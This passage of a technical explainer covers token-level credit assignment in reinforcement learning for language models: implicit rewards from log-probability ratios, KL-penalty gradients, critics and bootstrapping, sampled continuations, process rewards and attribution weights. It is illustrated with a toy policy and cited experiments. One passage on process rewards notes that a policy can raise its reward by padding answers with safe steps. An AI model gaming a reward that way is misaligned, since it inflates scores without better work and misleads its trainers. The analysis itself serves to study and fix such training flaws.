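Suppose training has raised the probability of the greeting "So" from 0.5 to 0.6 and left the plan's probabilities unchanged. In a reused answer, "So" has a ratio of 1.2 and plan A has a ratio of 1, although only the plan affects the reward. The extra weight on "So" only corrects for the fact that it is rarer in the old samples than in fresh ones. Averaged over both greetings, the push on the greeting's logit is 0.6 × (0.5 × 1.2 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6) = 0, as it would be with fresh samples. In a fresh answer, every ratio is exactly 1, however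 much each token contributed.

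## Reading token rewards off the log-probability ratio

Training on a reward makes a model's probabilities differ from its reference model's, so the ratio of the two, unlike an importance ratio, can contain information about the reward. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum of one term per token, and several methods use these terms as token rewards.

### Token rewards at the optimum

Let $\ell_t$ be the log-ratio of token $t$, meaning the logarithm of its probability under the policy $\pi$ divided by its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training with a penalty for drifting from the reference model maximizes

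$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R - \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t\Big].$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of $\sum_t \ell_t$ over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence between the two models, which is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise.

Let $V^*(h)$ be the highest value of this objective that any policy can reach from prefix $h$, counting the reward and the penalties on tokens still to come. For a complete answer, $V^*$ is just the reward $R$. Write $ha$ for the prefix $h$ followed by the token $a$. The best policy is then

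$$\pi^*(a \mid h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\,e^{(V^*(ha)-V^*(h))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(h) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\,e^{V^*(ha)/\beta}.$$

To check this, let any policy $\pi$ choose the next token at $h$ and let the best policy write the rest. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ shows that the objective is $V^*(h)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ at this prefix, so it is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

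Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)} = V^*(ha) - V^*(h).$$

The right-hand side is the token advantage under the penalized objective, leaving out the penalty on the token itself. If we included that penalty, every token's advantage would be zero, because the best policy can't gain by moving probability between tokens. When we sum over an answer, the $V^*$ terms between the two ends cancel, so the scaled log-ratios add up to $R - V^*(x)$, the reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

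The table applies this to the three-token policy, using its starting probabilities as the reference model.

| Token | Ordinary token advantage | Scaled log-ratio, $\beta = 1$ | Scaled log-ratio, $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either greeting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A | +0.3 | +0.226 | +0.020 |
| Plan B | −0.3 | −0.293 | −0.035 |
| Right, after plan A | +0.1 | +0.065 | +0.005 |
| Wrong, after plan A | −0.9 | −0.935 | −0.995 |
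| Right, after plan B | +0.7 | +0.584 | +0.060 |
| Wrong, after plan B | −0.3 | −0.416 | −0.940 |

With a strong penalty, the log-ratios are close to the ordinary advantages. If the penalty is weak, plan B gets almost no blame, because the optimal policy would nearly always go on to answer correctly after it. Nearly all the blame goes to a wrong final token. The log-ratio measures how much a token would lower the expected return under the optimal policy, which may be very different from its effect under the present policy.

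### From preferences to token rewards

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, dates from 2023 and uses only the total. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. Both answers have the same $V^*(x)$, so it cancels when we compare their rewards. DPO can therefore train the policy directly by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t \ell_t^{+} - \beta\sum_t \ell_t^{-}\Big),$$

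where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ and the plus sign marks the preferred answer. It doesn't need a separate reward model.

The original DPO derivation treated the whole answer as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived a token-by-token version and suggested that DPO learns to assign credit. Their evidence was a few examples. In one, they edited a summary of a post about a job interview, changing the salary offer to 250k and the job to a management position. Both changes stood out from most other tokens in the log-ratios of a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model. This is encouraging, but they had planted conspicuous errors, and they called for a larger study.

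Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, applied the same idea to reward models. They trained a language model $\pi_\phi$ to tell right answers from wrong ones, defining its reward for a whole answer as

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The log-ratio of each token or step then serves as an implicit process reward, a reward for a part of the answer that nobody has labelled. Training explicit process rewards usually requires a label for every step.

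*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a training method built on these rewards. The policy, the implicit reward model and the reference model all start as copies of one model. After each batch of graded answers, PRIME updates the implicit reward model and adds its token rewards to the usual reward for a correct result.

After 240 steps, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME averaged 41.0 on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9 when trained on the final reward alone. PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, although each step took 680 seconds instead of 531. The gain is substantial, but we can't infer from it whether the token rewards are accurate.

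### Before the optimum

Yuan and colleagues prove a result that seems to remove the need for an optimum. For any parameters $\phi$, the scaled log-ratios up to a prefix $h$ add up to

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta} \mid h\big],$$

where the average is over the ways the reference model might finish the answer. This is the same kind of quantity as $V^*$. But it predicts $r_\phi$, the model's own reward, which may differ from the true one. As Cui and colleagues note, PRIME's implicit reward model gives every token a reward of zero at the start. Those zeros correctly predict its own reward for the whole answer, which is also zero, but they contain no information about what is right.

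The implicit reward model also learns with a shared coefficient. With a label of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each answer's contribution to the training update is

$$\beta\,\big(\text{label} - \sigma(r_\phi(y))\big)\sum_t s_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the token score under $\pi_\phi$. At the start, $\sigma(r_\phi)$ is 0.5, so the first update is REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.5, multiplied by $\beta$. Any difference it learns between tokens has to emerge from averaging over many answers, as it does for an ordinary policy.

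The three-token policy shows how misleading the totals can be early in training. The table compares the optimum with the result of one average update, for $\beta = 1$ and a learning rate of 1.

| Answer | Total at the optimum | Total after one update |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, right | +0.291 | +0.077 |
| Plan A, wrong | −0.709 | +0.032 |
| Plan B, right | +0.291 | −0.005 |
| Plan B, wrong | −0.709 | −0.110 |

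After one update, a wrong answer with plan A scores higher than a right one with plan B. Plan A has become more probable, and the model hasn't yet learned enough about the final token to outweigh this.

Even a well-trained implicit reward model can go out of date. Cui and colleagues trained one on 500,000 additional examples and then froze it. Its accuracy in telling right answers from wrong ones started high but fell as the policy changed. The models they kept updating became more accurate.

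*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the method to agents, giving each action one reward and using the previous policy as the reference model. Its proof that training on whole runs is equivalent to learning step rewards also assumes an optimal implicit reward model.

### Many token rewards, one total

Even at the optimum, the log-ratios don't tell us which tokens a grader actually rewarded. We can choose any function $\Phi$ of the prefix that is zero at the prompt and at complete answers, and change each token's reward to

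$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t).$$

The added terms cancel when summed over the answer. Suppose the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, and let $\Phi$ be 5 after "So" and −2 after "So" followed by plan A.

| Token | Original reward | Added for the next prefix | Subtracted for the current prefix | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0 | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Plan A | 0 | −2 | +5 | −7 |
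| Right | 1 | 0 | −2 | +3 |

Both sets of rewards add up to 1. The second appears to show that the greeting is valuable and plan A is a disaster, but both lead to the same optimal policy and therefore the same log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues treat such rewards as equivalent. Choosing $V^*$ at unfinished prefixes as $\Phi$ gives the scaled log-ratios, and choosing the ordinary expected reward gives the ordinary token advantages. (Neither is zero at the prompt, so the totals also shift by a constant.)

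Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO can learn the best policy for any token-level reward, but this doesn't mean it can recover the reward itself.

With limited data, even the log-ratios are not uniquely determined. Suppose the only training pair has "So", plan A, right as the preferred answer and "So", plan B, wrong as the rejected one. With $\beta = 1$, we could raise the probability of plan A from 0.5 to 0.73 and change nothing else, or leave the plan probabilities unchanged and lower the probability of a wrong answer after plan B from 0.7 to 0.26. Both changes raise the difference between the answers' total log-ratios from 0 to 1, so they give the same DPO loss, but the first attributes the difference to the plan and the second to the final token.

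In PRIME, each token's coefficient includes the sum of the implicit rewards from that token onward. Without discounting, this sum equals the total $r_\phi(y)$ minus the implicit rewards of earlier tokens. With fresh samples, the earlier rewards don't affect the average update, because of the same cancellation. Baselines aside, PRIME's token rewards therefore have the same effect on the average update as adding $r_\phi(y)$ to the reward for the whole answer.

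One of Cui and colleagues' experiments fits this well. They tried the implicit reward model in two roles, writing $v_t$ for the sum of its token rewards before token $t$. As a baseline, it gave each token the coefficient $R - v_t$. As a source of rewards, it gave

$$R + r_\phi(y) - v_t.$$

The second version did much better, and they concluded that process reward models work better than value models. But the two coefficients differ only by $r_\phi(y)$, which is the same for every token in the answer. The improvement must have come from this extra reward for the whole answer, which, unlike a grade of 1 or 0, can differ between two right answers. So the improvement isn't evidence that the token rewards identify the important tokens.

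### How well the log-ratios generalize

Yuan and colleagues tested their implicit rewards by choosing the best of up to 64 solutions to each problem on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They scored each solution by its lowest step reward. Their models beat their own version of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling many continuations, and used less than 1/38 of the computation for collecting data and training.

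This suggests that the step rewards contain useful information, but choosing a good solution is easier than finding the mistake in a bad one. It is less clear that the theory explains the success, because leaving out the reference model caused little or no loss of accuracy when the implicit reward model came from a model already trained on preferences. Without the reference model, the scores are no longer log-ratios, so the derivation doesn't apply.

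*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) compares implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a reward from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Both kinds started from the same language models and learned from the same data. In a simple test, the models learned to prefer agreeing with a statement over disagreeing, using four wordings of each. Both kinds ranked every pair of those wordings correctly. The explicit models did so again on paraphrases, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

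The table shows how often each kind ranked pairs correctly in more realistic tests, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
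| Mathematics | Mathematics answers in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did much worse when the wording changed, but not when the subject changed. Razin and colleagues trace this to how log-probabilities depend on particular tokens. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of other tokens, including synonyms, at similar prefixes. For single-token answers, they prove that an implicit reward model trained with fixed internal representations does no better than guessing on tokens absent from its training data.

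An implicit model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them. On a puzzle about finding a route through a graph that visits every point once, an implicit model picked out the correct routes 99.3% of the time but couldn't generate any. So having to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them can't be why implicit models do worse.

These tests used rewards for whole answers, so they don't directly measure token rewards. But an answer's implicit reward is the sum of its token rewards, so if that sum ranks a paraphrase wrongly, at least some of the token rewards must be misleading too.

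There is less evidence on whether token rewards can locate errors. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) compares a model's token probabilities with those of a "reviser", which is given the finished answer and whether it was right. The differences were concentrated on a small share of the tokens. The paper interprets this as the reviser locating the error, and illustrates it with one wrong answer. But the differences could also be concentrated on the wrong tokens, so this interpretation needs to be checked against known errors.

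ProcessBench provides such a check by asking models to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses it to test a related method, which scores each step by the change in a reward model's score from the start of the step to its end. These changes also telescope. The task is hard for models trained on step labels, whose scores in the paper range from 28.4 to 73.5 out of 100. These scores combine accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. Good performance at choosing between whole answers is not a substitute for this kind of test.

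### The gradient of the drift penalty

The drift penalty is a sum over tokens. Each token affects the penalty at its own prefix and also determines which prefixes come later, and therefore which later penalties the model incurs. Differentiating each term separately misses the second effect, as Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

If $K(h)$ is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at prefix $h$, the full gradient is

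$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \ell_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla K(h_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t s_t\sum_{k>t}\ell_k\Big].$$

Differentiating each term with its prefix held fixed gives only the first part of the gradient. The second part multiplies each token's score by the sum of the log-ratios of all later tokens.

Suppose the three-token policy has learned to answer correctly 95% of the time after plan B, while the reference model does so 30% of the time, and the two models agree everywhere else. The KL divergence is 0.963 after plan B and zero at every other prefix. Both models choose between the plans with the same probabilities, so the first part of the gradient is zero for the plan's logit. But only plan B leads to a prefix with a penalty. The full gradient of the penalty for that logit is −0.24, so reducing the penalty means choosing plan A more often.

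An even simpler mistake is to treat $\ell_t$ as a loss and differentiate it. The reference model is fixed, so the gradient of $\ell_t$ is just the token score, which averages to zero. The program then adds noise without restraining drift at all. Many GRPO implementations instead differentiate

$$\ell_t + e^{-\ell_t} - 1.$$

This has the same average as $\ell_t$ at each prefix and is usually less noisy, but it doesn't give the right gradient for the penalty. Tang and Munos show that its gradient at each prefix is that of the KL divergence with the two models swapped, and still leaves out the effect on later prefixes.

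A program avoids these problems if it subtracts the log-ratios from the reward as plain numbers and gives each token the sum from that token onward, because REINFORCE then produces the full gradient. Lambert notes that many programs for training reasoning models now leave out the penalty.

The practical effect depends on how much the models differ. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH problems with a mild penalty and found little difference between the correct token-level gradient and the swapped one. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL divergence, the swapped version made little progress, and the full gradient worked faster than the best token-by-token version.

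The missing part also affects token rewards read off the log-ratios, because the derivation assumes that the policy has optimized the full penalty. With $\beta = 1$, a three-token policy trained with only the first part of the gradient would end up choosing plan A with probability 0.604 instead of 0.627. Its log-ratios for a right answer would add up to 0.254 with plan A and 0.351 with plan B, although both answers earn the same reward.

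## Methods that give tokens different coefficients

Besides log-probability ratios, developers can use a critic, extra samples, a model that scores reasoning steps, or a measure of how strongly each token influenced the result to give the tokens of an answer different coefficients. Some of these methods reduce the noise in the update without changing its average, while others change what the policy learns.

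### A test for the average update

Suppose a method gives the token $y_t$ the coefficient $c_t$. Once we fix the prefix and the token, the token score can't vary, so only the mean of $c_t$ matters for the average. With fresh samples, the average update is the gradient of the expected reward if

$$\mathbb{E}[c_t \mid h_t, y_t] = Q(h_t, y_t) + f(h_t).$$

Here $f$ can be any function of the prefix, because the scores at a prefix average to zero. The reward passes this test with $f = 0$, and the token advantage passes with $f = -V$. Most other coefficients change the average update. (Multiplying all of them by the same positive number changes only the size of the step.)

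Coefficients that pass the test can still differ greatly in noise. The table compares the variance in the three-token policy for one sampled answer.

| Logit | Shared coefficient, baseline of 0.6 | Exact token advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting, $u$ | 0.060 | 0 |
| Plan, $v$ | 0.038 | 0 |
| Answer after plan A, $w_A$ | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| Answer after plan B, $w_B$ | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| Total | 0.123 | 0.059 |

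With exact advantages, the greeting gets no push in any sample. The push on the plan's logit is always 0.15, because plan A gives 0.3 × 0.5 and plan B gives −0.3 × −0.5. The logits for the final answer become noisier, since a wrong answer after plan A now has a coefficient of −0.9 instead of −0.6. But the total variance falls by half, and the reduction grows with the number of irrelevant tokens. For an answer with 100 greetings, the noise scale would fall from about 170 with the shared coefficient to about 1.6, the same as with one greeting.

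Nobody knows the exact advantages in a real model, so every method either estimates them or uses something else. The table sorts the main methods by how they do on the test.

| Coefficient | Effect on the average update |
|---|---|
| Reward minus a critic's prediction at the prefix | None, however bad the critic |
| Change in the average reward of fresh continuations | None |
| Change in a critic's prediction | None if the critic is exact, otherwise a bias |
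| Shared coefficient times a weight that depends only on the prefix | Rescales the contribution of each prefix |
| Shared coefficient times a weight that depends on the token or on later text | Can favor tokens that have no effect on the reward |
| Extra rewards for intermediate steps | Changes the objective unless the extra rewards cancel over the answer |

A weight that depends only on the prefix, such as one based on entropy, still gives the greeting zero credit on average, but one that depends on the token and the outcome may give it nonzero credit. Suppose a method doubles the coefficient of "Well" in right answers, perhaps because the token scores highly there on some measure of influence. With a baseline of 0.6, the coefficient of "Well" then averages 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, while that of "So" still averages zero. The average push on the greeting's logit is 0.06 towards "Well",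 and unlike random drift, it has the same direction at every step.

### Critics and bootstrapping

A critic learns to predict the final reward of a sampled answer from each prefix $h$ of that answer. Minimizing the squared error moves its prediction $\hat V(h)$ towards the average reward of sampled answers that begin with $h$.

Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, turns these predictions into coefficients. If we count the prediction for a finished answer as its actual reward, the change in prediction at token $t$ is $\delta_t = \hat V(h_{t+1}) - \hat V(h_t)$. Without discounting, the coefficient is

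$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the changes telescope to $R - \hat V(h_t)$, so the critic serves only as a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$, only the first change remains, and the critic's next prediction replaces the reward for every token except the last. Replacing actual rewards with the critic's own predictions is called bootstrapping.

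Bootstrapping reduces noise but makes the update depend on the critic's accuracy. Suppose a critic for the three-token policy predicts 0.6 after either plan, even though the plans differ in value. At $\lambda = 1$, the plan's coefficient is $R - 0.6$, and the average push on its logit is the correct 0.15. At $\lambda = 0$, the coefficient is always zero, so the policy learns nothing about the plan. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the average push is $0.15\,\lambda$.

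In a long answer, even a value of $\lambda$ close to 1 means heavy bootstrapping. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight of only about 0.00004 in the coefficient of the first of 200 tokens. Wei and colleagues avoid this dependence on length by setting

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T},$$

a rule they take from an earlier method called VAPO. The final reward's weight in the first token's coefficient is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ for any long answer. It is 0.00005 for $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.14 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha = 1.5$.

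### Fresh continuations

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found in *VinePPO* that PPO's critics often misjudged the expected reward on math problems and ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance.

VinePPO estimates values with extra sampling instead of a critic. The program takes an unfinished answer, samples $K$ new continuations from the model, and averages their rewards. It does this at the start and end of each reasoning step, and every token in the step gets the difference between the two averages as its coefficient. The program doesn't train on the extra continuations directly.

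Kazemnejad and colleagues note that the resulting gradient is unbiased for any $K$, even 1. It stays unbiased when all tokens in a step share one coefficient, because for a token in the middle of a step, the average at the end of the step has mean $Q(h_t, y_t)$, and the average at the start depends only on earlier text.

However, a small $K$ can increase the noise. In the three-token policy, estimating the values before and after the greeting from one continuation each gives the greeting's logit a variance of 0.12, twice the variance from the shared coefficient with a baseline. With eight continuations each, the variance falls to 0.015.

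The experiments used models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of math problems. Every method trained on 64 answers per question, not counting VinePPO's extra continuations. VinePPO used the same settings as PPO for everything except the advantages, and it was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and several other methods. Its training rounds generally took longer, but it reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. It also did better on test problems at the same training accuracy. Most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success, as we would expect, because only a limited number of tokens in an answer can change that chance much.

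Later methods try to get similar information with fewer samples. Zhang describes SPO, which estimates values only at the boundaries between larger segments, and TEMPO, which arranges the continuations in a tree. GiGPO, a method for agents, finds states that several attempts at a task have reached and compares what happened next. These methods require returning to an earlier state. For a math problem, the program only has to feed the text back in, although the survey cites evidence that this doesn't exactly restore the model's internal state and adds some noise. For an agent, the program may have to restore files, a browser session or a database, which can take minutes.

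### What a critic may look at

Another solution is to give the critic information that the policy doesn't have, such as the reference answer or other attempts at the same problem. This is possible because only the policy has to work after training. According to *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the critic's prediction can serve as a baseline without changing the average update, provided that the extra information is independent of the next token at every prefix.

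Other attempts at the problem meet this condition, unlike the rest of the same answer. A critic given the answer's own reward can predict it perfectly, which makes $R - \hat V$ zero everywhere and leaves nothing to learn from. Manvi and colleagues trained such a critic as a check. Its training error fell to zero, but its predictions were uncorrelated with the useful critic's token values.

Their main critic estimates the value of a prefix using up to 32 graded attempts at the same problem as input. To test it, they estimated the true value at nine points in each of 16 answers by sampling eight continuations from each point. In the middle third of the answers, the new critic had a mean squared error of 0.12, compared with 0.29 for an ordinary critic. Predicting 0.5 every time would give an error of at most 0.25, so the ordinary critic did worse there than a constant prediction.

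They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 sampled answers, with the critic frozen. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Method | $\lambda$ | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 9.5 | 45.6 | 72.4 |
| GRPO | – | 19.0 | 58.1 | 79.6 |
| PPO, ordinary critic | 0.99 | 17.3 | 55.1 | 78.9 |
| PPO, ordinary critic | 0 | 11.5 | 47.8 | 71.5 |
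| PPO, in-context critic | 0.99 | 16.6 | 57.4 | 79.8 |
| PPO, in-context critic | 0 | 29.3 | 70.3 | 84.7 |

With full bootstrapping ($\lambda = 0$), the ordinary critic lost almost all the benefit of training, while the in-context critic beat every other method by a wide margin. The safety condition covers only critics used as baselines, so it doesn't explain this success. At $\lambda = 0$, the result depends on the critic's accuracy.

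Manvi and colleagues' interpretation of $\lambda = 0.99$ as relying on the actual reward holds only near the end of an answer. For the first of 1,000 tokens, the final reward has a weight of about 0.00004, so nearly all the credit comes from the critic's predictions, as it does with $\lambda = 0$. The main difference is that $\lambda = 0$ uses the change in the critic's prediction over a single token, while $\lambda = 0.99$ uses a weighted sum of changes over roughly the next hundred.

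The comparison with GRPO also doesn't account for the extra data the critic used. Both methods trained the policy on 1,024 answers, but the critic had already been trained on a large collection of graded answers and was given more of them as input when evaluating each new one. Fine-tuning the policy on the successful answers in that collection raised its AIME score only to 13.0, so more data alone doesn't explain the gain. But the experiment used one small model, only mathematics and a single round of adaptation. In a longer run, the critic would have to remain accurate as the policy changed.

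### When a critic helps

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei et al.) is the broadest comparison between critics and shared coefficients, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In each setting, PPO and GRPO started from the same policy and used the same objective, so they differed mainly in how they computed the coefficients. The researchers varied the number of answers or attempts in each update, the amount of bootstrapping and the difficulty of the task.

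| | Simulated control | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small network | 3-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
| Longest attempt | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens, 64 turns |
| Batch sizes | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Updates per run | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training runs per setting | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The terminal agents ran commands in a sandbox, and hidden tests checked whether they had completed the task. The critics had privileged information, such as a reference solution in mathematics or the hidden tests in the terminal tasks. For the language models, the researchers also trained each critic in advance.

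Methods with a critic generally did better at small batch sizes. In mathematics, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16. With 1,024 or more answers per batch, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. In the terminal tasks, both versions of PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, but all three methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048.

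The next table shows the batch size at which GRPO caught up with PPO. "GRPO from 256" means that GRPO led at batch size 256 and every larger size. The label "tie from 256" means that PPO did not lead at 256 or any larger size, and that the two tied at the largest.

| Task | Heavy bootstrapping ($\alpha = 0.1$) | Light ($\alpha = 0.5$) | Lightest ($\alpha = 1.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
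| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| Running robot, 5 actions | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| Running robot, 25 actions | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| Running robot, 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
| Mathematics | GRPO from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
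| Terminal agents | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

The crossover mostly shifted to larger batches on longer tasks, and also did on the harder control task. The terminal tasks also needed larger batches than mathematics, but we can't attribute this to length alone because the model, subject and training set-up also differed.

The trade-off between bias and noise can explain the crossover. A bias adds a factor $c$ to the formula for the expected cosine between the update and the true gradient, which becomes

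$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where $\nu$ is the noise scale, $B$ is the batch size and $c$ is the cosine between the method's average update and the true gradient. Larger batches remove the noise but can't raise the cosine above $c$.

Suppose a critic reduces the noise scale from 1,000 to 100 but has a $c$ of 0.8. With 100 answers per batch, the expected cosine is 0.57 with the critic and 0.30 without it. The two cosines are equal at 1,500 answers per batch. At 10,000, the cosine is 0.80 with the critic and 0.95 without it. If longer answers made both noise scales ten times as large, the cosines would be equal at 15,000 answers instead.

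Wei and colleagues measured these quantities on the running robot. PPO's average update was always less aligned with the true gradient than GRPO's, and PPO's noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. Heavy bootstrapping reduced alignment more as training went on. The formula closely predicted the measured cosines. In language models, reused samples and the Adam optimizer weaken the link between the cosine and training progress.

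A further control experiment suggests that a critic can be useful without bootstrapping. At $\lambda = 1$, PPO's scores were within 0.004 of those for the lightest bootstrapping at every batch size. A critic used only as a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, so there was little reason to accept the bias from bootstrapping in these tasks.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Developers often train one on labels from sampled continuations, so its scores estimate the chance of success, as a critic's predictions do. The two differ mainly in how training uses their outputs.

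If each step's reward is the change in the score, the rewards telescope when summed, and the method resembles a critic with full bootstrapping. Using the score itself as the reward changes the policy's objective. Ten steps that each score 0.9 then receive a total of 9 points, while five such steps receive 4.5, even if both solutions are equally likely to be right. The policy can therefore increase its reward by padding its answers with safe steps. According to Zhang, PURE addresses this kind of exploitation by valuing each step by the lowest score from that point on, instead of the sum.

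Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, divide a step's score further, among its tokens. Their method, P2T, estimates how much the score would change if a meaningless token replaced each token in turn. Using the gradient of the score with respect to the token's representation, it gets an estimate for every token at once. If $I_i$ is the estimate for token $i$ and $r_s$ the score of the step, the token's reward is

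$$r_s\Big(1 + \eta\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}\Big),$$

with $\eta = 0.5$ by default. P2T adds this reward to GRPO's shared coefficient. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, it raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 48.0 with GRPO alone to 53.8, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 26.4 to 35.8.

These gains are large, but attribution to tokens may contribute little to them. The fractions in the formula add up to 1 over a step, so in a step of 50 tokens, attribution changes the average token's reward by only 1%. Nearly all of the added signal is the process reward model's score for the whole step, which GRPO alone doesn't use. The formula also ignores the sign of $I_i$, so in a step with a positive score, a token that lowered the score can receive extra reward. Wu and colleagues tried a version that used the sign, and it did worse, which is hard to explain if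 the estimates identify which tokens deserve credit.

### Dropping the end of a failed attempt

MART-GRPO, a robot-training method from Zhao and colleagues, removes the penalty on everything after the last unrecovered error in a failed attempt. For example, if a robot drops a hammer and can't pick it up, training does not penalize its efforts to pick it up.

Their theorem gives two conditions under which a program can drop these penalties without changing the average GRPO update. The decision to stop must depend only on what has happened so far, and the expected contribution of all later actions to the gradient must be zero. The second condition holds if success has become impossible, or if the outcome no longer depends on what the policy does. When both conditions hold, removing the rest of the penalty can't increase the variance.

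In practice, MART-GRPO doesn't meet the first condition. A vision-language model processes the whole video of a failed attempt to find the last visible error that the robot didn't recover from. Whether an error was the last one depends on later events, which can create a bias even when success is already impossible. Suppose the robot can no longer succeed and moves left or right with equal probability, and the model mistakes a move to the left for another error. The program keeps the penalty on moving left but drops it on moving right, so training discourages moving left for no reason. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover boundaries chosen in hindsight, and they derive a limit on the bias.

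An answer may also still be able to succeed after the chosen point. If the program treated plan B in the three-token policy as a fatal error, it would drop the penalty on wrong answers after plan B but keep the credit for right ones. With a baseline of 0.6, this would reduce the average push towards the right answer after plan B from 0.105 to 0.042.

After 40 updates on seven simulated tasks, the average success rate was 68.6% with MART-GRPO and 65.0% with GRPO. The researchers also ran two controls on two of the tasks. One reduced the penalty on every action in a failed attempt by the same factor, and the other stopped the penalty at random points.

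| Method | Hammer task | Handover task |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.2% | 34.8% |
| Smaller penalties throughout | 77.7% | 40.6% |
| Penalties that stop at random | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| MART-GRPO | 81.3% | 43.8% |

Smaller penalties alone gave half of the improvement on the first task and about two thirds on the second. The remaining 3 to 4 points may come from choosing the right place to stop. However, each figure comes from 256 test episodes, which is too few to be confident about a difference of that size.

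### Weights from attribution and masking

Other methods multiply the shared coefficient by a measure of each token's influence on the finished answer. This measure can differ greatly from the token's advantage. For example, a digit copied into every later line may look very influential even if the model would have corrected a mistake in it immediately.

Khandoga and colleagues use their masking test to set token weights. They hide up to ten passages of reasoning in each answer, one at a time, then give tokens in the most influential passage a weight of 4 and those in the least influential a weight of 0.5. These weights depend on the sampled tokens and the final answer, so they don't meet the condition for leaving the average gradient unchanged.

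The researchers trained three models on grade-school math problems with three random seeds each. One control used random weights, and another used inverted weights, which were highest for the least influential passages. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Model | Equal weights | Influence weights | Random weights | Inverted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
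| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.2 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

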